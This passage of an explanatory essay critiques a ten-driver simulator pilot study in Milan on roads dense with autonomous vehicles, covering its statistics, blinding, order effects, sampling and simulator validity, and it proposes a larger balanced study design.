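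| Smoother | 5 of 9 | 1.0 | 21 to 86% |

All three intervals include 50%. The vote on overall preference is compatible with anywhere from a little over a third to nine in ten drivers preferring the AV-dense road.

The sign test ignores how strongly people felt, which matters for the safety question. Six of the eight drivers who found the AV-dense road safer said "definitely", while both who disagreed said "partially". The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives strong answers more weight, gives a p-value of 0.02 for safety and 0.09 for overall preference. The evidence that these drivers felt safer on the AV-dense road is therefore better than the sign test suggests, but still not strong. Choosing a test after seeing the answers often makes it possible to find a significant result, and a strict correction for asking three questions would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.017. Even a low p-value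 only makes chance an unlikely explanation, and there are several others.

### How many drivers a study needs

The power of a study is the probability that it will give a significant result if the effect is real. With ten participants, a sign test is significant only if the vote is nine to one or unanimous. If 70% of all drivers truly preferred the AV-dense road, the probability of such a vote in its favour would be

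10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ = 0.149

or about 15%. The Milan study would therefore probably have missed a fairly strong preference.

Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. If 70% of people held a preference, a ten-person study could reach significance only if at least nine participants held it. A reader who saw only the significant results would think the preference nearly universal.

The number of people needed for 80% power, the usual target, rises steeply as opinion becomes more evenly divided.

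| Drivers who truly prefer the AV-dense road | Participants needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12 |
| 80% | 20 |
| 70% | about 50 |
| 60% | about 200 |

A larger sample would not fix the other weaknesses of the Milan study. If a thousand drivers took the same two drives and answered the same three questions, the confidence interval would be narrow, but the estimate might still be wrong.

### Knowing which road was which

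The answer options in Milan named each road by its AV share, so participants who noticed little difference could still favour the road with more AVs, for example to please a team developing AV software. If four of the ten had done this and the other six had split evenly, the vote would have been seven to three, which was the actual vote on overall preference.

*Can Humans Detect AI* (2026), a paper on AI-written text, reviews some evidence that demand effects like this are weaker than researchers fear. Corneille and Lush (2023) distinguished knowing a study's hypothesis from wanting to comply with it and being able to, and people who know it do not always change their answers. Mummolo and Peterson (2019) told people the hypothesis in a test with more than 12,000 participants and found that this did not alter the results.

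That test used survey experiments, though, in which people respond to something they have just read. The Milan drivers had to compare two stretches of traffic that may have felt much the same, so the label could have influenced them more. The label is a plausible explanation for the Milan vote on safety, but nobody has tested it.

Researchers can easily avoid the problem by calling the roads "the first drive" and "the second drive". They can also describe the study in true but general terms, such as research on city driving, and ask participants at the end what they think it was about. *Average Estimates in Line Graphs Are Biased Toward Areas of Higher Variability* (2023) reports an experiment in which ten people guessed the purpose, and excluding them from the analysis gave essentially the same results. Excluding people who guessed would have been useless in Milan, because the answer options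 gave the purpose away to everyone.

### Which drive came first

Suppose drivers don't care about the AV share, but 70% prefer whichever drive comes second because by then they are used to the simulator. If everyone drove the AV-dense road second, 70% would prefer it. If half drove it first and half drove it second, the order effect would cancel out and 50% would prefer it.

Drivers may also carry over opinions from one drive to the next. The 28 people in Qiao and colleagues' study saw less risk in AVs after one simulator session, so participants might feel safer on a second road whatever its share of AVs. In *Portobello* (2024), 32 people took the same automated trip in a laboratory simulator and in a real car on the road, with half of them starting in the simulator. Fourteen of the 32 made different decisions at crossings the second time.

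When participants drive more than two roads, researchers can balance the order with a Latin square, a set of orders in which every condition appears equally often in every position. For conditions A, B and C, the orders ABC, BCA and CAB are enough. Random order also works, but balances positions only roughly. When Chen and colleagues randomised the order of their four truck shares, each share appeared in each position between 8 and 22 times, so they included position in their statistical models.

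*Steering Feedback in Dynamic Driving Simulators* (2025) combined random order with blinding. Participants drove a real car for a lap, then drove four simulated versions of it, rating each immediately after its lap without knowing which version it was. The study was single-blind, meaning the researchers did know. In a double-blind study, the person running the session does not know either, so they cannot accidentally hint at the answer.

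### Ten young drivers

The Milan participants were 22 to 33 years old. Samples like this are common in simulator research. *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen, Robert and colleagues, 2019) studied 30 drivers recruited at an American university, 22 of them men, with an average age of 25.7. A confidence interval does not account for such a narrow sample, which probably overstates public acceptance of AVs because younger people are more willing to accept them.

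Age is not the only way participants differ from the public. In *How to Design Valid Simulator Studies for Investigating User Experience*, Hock, Kraus and colleagues (2018) point out that laboratories recruiting on their own premises mostly get students, who are alike in education, experience and reasons for taking part. An advertisement that mentions autonomous driving attracts people who are curious about it. Hock and colleagues recommend recruiting people who are not students, considering how the advertisement describes the study, and asking participants at the end why they came.

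### A few minutes of a new experience

Hock and colleagues found that training in published studies lasted from two minutes to two days. One team they cite found that drivers stop benefiting after about five minutes, or eight minutes for people over 65. Others found that people took between 10 and 30 minutes to feel comfortable. The ten minutes of practice in Milan were probably enough for participants to learn the controls, but some may still have been getting used to the simulator.

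Practice does little to make the traffic itself less novel. A short study usually records first reactions, and people who met the same AVs every morning might come to feel differently. A driver who likes how cautiously AVs enter a roundabout might be tired of waiting behind them after a month. Another might find them unnerving at first and later stop noticing them. *Acceptance and Trust* (2023) cites research showing that people who use an automated car without running into its limits soon overestimate what it can do. People who share a simulated road with AVs that never fail could also overestimate them.

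Longer drives would help, but they make people ill. Hock and colleagues report that 80 to 90% of participants in simulator studies have some symptoms of simulator sickness, that 5 to 30% cannot finish, and that symptoms grow during the first hour. Several short visits on different days are therefore better than one long visit. Researchers can ask the same questions each time and stop once the answers stop changing.

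### One road and one kind of AV

All ten participants drove at the same roundabout, among AVs that ran the same software. The result may not hold for a motorway, where nobody has to wait for a gap to enter, or for AVs with different software. Testing more participants in the same setup would give a better estimate of how people respond to it, but would not show whether they respond the same way to other roads or software.

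The simulated human drivers were also limited. Ferrarotti and colleagues tuned only seven settings, including a reaction time of about half a second and a gap of at least 1.35 seconds between vehicles. Real drivers differ from one another far more, and some are drunk or looking at their phones. Azimi and Tavakoli (2025), in *Simulation for All*, warn that results from simulators with scripted road users may not apply to real streets, especially results about trust and perceived safety. Participants in Milan could have undervalued AVs because the simulated drivers never did anything reckless, or overvalued them if those drivers moved stiffly or hesitated when a real driver would have gone.

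Researchers can test whether the preference for roads with many AVs holds more widely by using several roads, several kinds of AV software and a realistic mixture of human drivers. The evidence would be much more convincing if the preference appeared on most of the roads and with most of the software.

Using several roads would still not separate the effect of the AV share from the effects of how the cars drive and how fast the traffic moves, which were also mixed together in Milan. To separate them, researchers have to vary one factor and hold the others constant, as TRL did by varying only the roof sensors.

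### Does a simulator give the same answer as a road?

A simulator has absolute validity if it produces the same numbers as a real road, and relative validity if a change in conditions has the same kind of effect in the simulator as on the road. *Beyond Basics* uses the example of a study of sober and drunk drivers. If both groups drove faster in the simulator than on the road, the simulator would lack absolute validity. It would still have relative validity if alcohol changed people's driving in the same way in both places.

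The Milan comparison needs only relative validity, meaning that the road that felt safer in the simulator would also feel safer in the city, even if both simulated roads felt safer than any real one. This standard is less demanding than absolute validity, but simulators do not always meet it. The *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies*, published in 2019, covered 44 direct comparisons between simulated and real driving. About half of the simulators achieved absolute or relative validity, and about a third gave results that were not valid. Realistic simulators were not reliably better than basic ones, so the Milan laboratory's moving platform and 270-degree screen do not guarantee valid results.

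In research for the U.S. Department of Transportation, a team recreated two real roundabouts, in Maryland and Arizona, on four simulators. Drivers' performance in the simulators matched real-road performance well in both absolute and relative terms, and simulator motion made no consistent difference. In *Driving simulator for road safety design*, Meocci, Terrosi and colleagues (2024) compared a simulator with field tests of road-safety measures and found relative validity throughout and absolute validity on some stretches of road.

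These studies mostly measured how people drove, whereas the Milan questions were about how people felt. In *Validation of a driving simulator for research into human factors issues* (Tomasevic, Horberry and colleagues, 2019), 20 people rated how safe they felt in an automated vehicle on the road and in a simulator. The ratings were similar, although with so few people a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed.

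In *Portobello*, participants rated the laboratory as safer than the road, at 4.58 compared with 4.16 on a five-point scale. Their trust and anxiety ratings did not clearly differ between the two settings. One participant said the road had more real obstacles to think about. The laboratory ratings therefore lacked absolute validity for perceived safety. The study could not test relative validity for AV share because the researchers did not vary the traffic.

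People in a simulator also know that nobody can get hurt. At the first crossing in *Portobello*, 11 of the 32 participants told the car to go while a virtual pedestrian was about to cross, and six virtual collisions followed. Someone who does not mind hitting a simulated pedestrian may not be much bothered when a simulated car cuts in, and so may report little difference between a road full of careful AVs and one full of human drivers.

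Drivers may also be less able to perceive the difference in a simulator. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which simulator drivers braked less, responded more slowly and were less sensitive to how fast they were closing on the car ahead than drivers in real traffic. Many AVs differ from human drivers by small differences in how smoothly they move. A null result from a simulator might therefore be due to the equipment.

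### What ten interviews could have shown

Ten people are too few to estimate what share of drivers prefer a given road, but interviews with a varied group of ten will turn up most of the common reasons for liking or disliking it. If one driver in five has a particular worry about AV-dense roads, the probability of hearing it at least once in ten interviews is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If only one driver in twenty has it, the probability is 40%.

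The Milan study does not give participants' reasons for their answers. Its title describes it as a "qualitative evaluation", but its three multiple-choice questions produce counts. At least one participant found the AV-dense road safer but still preferred the other one, and an interviewer could have asked why.

*A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) uses interviews with Tesla drivers because many surveys ask people to imagine automated vehicles they have never used. Interviews with people who use the technology show why they use it as they do. On real roads, unexpected events give people more to talk about, and *Designing for Dignity while Driving* notes that qualitative researchers often value this lack of control. It also notes that most simulators concentrate on vision and reproduce sound, motion and smell poorly. Simulators therefore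 leave out most of what blind passengers experience on a journey.

Researchers judge such studies by different standards from polls. Random sampling matters less than variety, so a good study of drivers would include nervous ones, older ones and taxi drivers rather than ten similar volunteers. Many researchers continue until new interviews stop producing new themes, which they call saturation. Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba proposed four widely used criteria in 1985:

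- Credibility: whether the account fits what the participants meant. Researchers can check by showing it to them.
- Transferability: whether the report describes the people and the setting well enough for readers to judge if the findings apply elsewhere.
- Dependability: whether the researchers documented their methods well enough for someone else to follow them.
- Confirmability: whether the conclusions come from what participants said rather than from what the researchers expected. It helps if two people sort the comments independently and look for cases that contradict the main finding.

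### The case for pilot studies

Ferrarotti and colleagues could reply that most of this criticism misses the point of their study. They described the sessions with the ten participants as "preliminary tests" and recommended a larger and more diverse group next time. Much of their achievement was connecting a traffic simulator to a driving simulator, with the same road network in both and a delay of only 5 milliseconds. It would have been wasteful to recruit 200 people before knowing whether the connection worked.

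Pilot studies reveal faults that nobody predicted. The *Portobello* team had planned to disguise a car with a hidden human driver as an AV. In pilot sessions, the sounds of the pedals and the steering wheel gave the driver away, so in the main study the team told participants that a researcher was driving. Even then, one participant forgot to pretend that the car was driving itself when rating trust in it. A pilot can also suggest what to study next. The Milan votes make it worth testing whether drivers like AV-dense roads because they feel safer there, even when the traffic flows no better.

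A pilot is a bad way to estimate the size of an effect. Suppose a team used the Milan vote on safety to plan its next study, assuming that 80% of drivers find the AV-dense road safer. It would need 20 participants. If the true figure were 60%, a study of that size would have only a 13% chance of a significant result. The team might then conclude that the pilot had been wrong, even though most drivers do find the road safer.

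The reply also doesn't cover how the study presents its results. The abstract reports that participants perceived the road with 80% AVs as safer, but it omits the sample size, which was ten. Someone who reads only the abstract cannot tell that the study was a pilot.

### A study that could settle the question

In a better study, each participant would drive on four versions of the same road. The other cars would drive either like AVs or like human drivers, and in each case they would appear both with and without the roof sensors that make them look like AVs.

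| Road | Cars that drive like AVs | Cars that look like AVs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% |
| B | 80% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 80% |
| D | 80% | 80% |

The main question would be whether drivers prefer D, an ordinary AV-dense road, to A. Comparing B with A would show whether they like how AVs drive, and comparing C with A would show whether they like the idea of having AVs around them.

It seems reasonable to design the study to detect a 60 to 40 preference, since a smaller one would hardly matter to a city. With 240 people who express a preference, the main comparison would have about an 87% chance of detecting it. The other two comparisons would each have about an 80% chance, even with a stricter significance threshold of 0.025 to account for testing two. If 15% of volunteers dropped out because of sickness and 10% of the rest had no preference, researchers would need to recruit about 315.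 They should match the volunteers to the driving population by age, sex and experience, and advertise the study as one of everyday driving.

Participants would practise until they felt comfortable, then drive each version of their road for about ten minutes, with orders balanced by a Latin square. To avoid relying on one place and one kind of AV, researchers would use three roads, such as a roundabout, a junction without lights and a motorway, and three styles of AV software, from cautious to assertive. They would assign 35 people to each of the nine combinations, and each person would keep the same one throughout. The simulated human drivers would vary as much as real ones do.

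AV software might also make the journey quicker. For half of the participants, researchers would add enough traffic to roads B and D to make all four journeys take the same time. If the preference for D disappeared in that half, drivers probably liked D because it saved time. The study could detect a difference between the two halves only if it was about 18 percentage points or more.

**Blinding.** Participants would know the roads only as the first, second, third and fourth drive. They would have to see the sensors, but nobody would tell them the AV shares or the hypothesis. Everyone would read the same short description of what AVs can and cannot do. It would follow Hock and colleagues' advice not to present AVs as flawless. A computer would choose the order of the drives and keep it from the person running the session. At the end, researchers would ask participants what they thought the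 study was about and repeat the analysis without those who had guessed the hypothesis.

Participants would rank the four roads, with ties allowed, then choose one for a final drive so that their ranking had a consequence. Hock and colleagues suggest linking payment to how people drive, and a small deduction for each collision would give participants a reason to take the traffic seriously. Researchers would interview about 20 people with differing rankings about their reasons. A week later, everyone would return to drive A and D again, along with a road that had no AVs. This would show whether preferences lasted after the novelty wore off, and whether people who preferred D to A liked the road without AVs best. The two visits would take about two and a half hours per person, or some 800 hours of simulator time in total, which is about six months at 30 hours a week.

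The researchers would publish their analysis plan before the first drive. They would first compare D with A using a sign test, and make the other two comparisons only if the difference was significant. They would then use a regression model to check whether the result varied with age, order, road or AV style. With 240 people, the 95% interval would extend about six points either side of the estimate, so the study could also show that neither road had a large advantage, if the whole interval for D fell between 40% and 60%.

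Because the result would still come from a simulator, researchers could check its relative validity by taking about 40 of the participants to a test track with ten other cars, all driven by professionals. Following the method of the Delft field test, they would put fake roof sensors on two of the cars for one drive and on eight for another. The professionals would drive the same way each time, so this would test only the effect of appearance (the comparison between A and C). Participants would have real cars around them and a real reason to care how those cars were driven, though the track would not reproduce a city full of AVs. If they reacted to the sensors as they had in the simulator, the rest of the simulator's results would be easier to believe.
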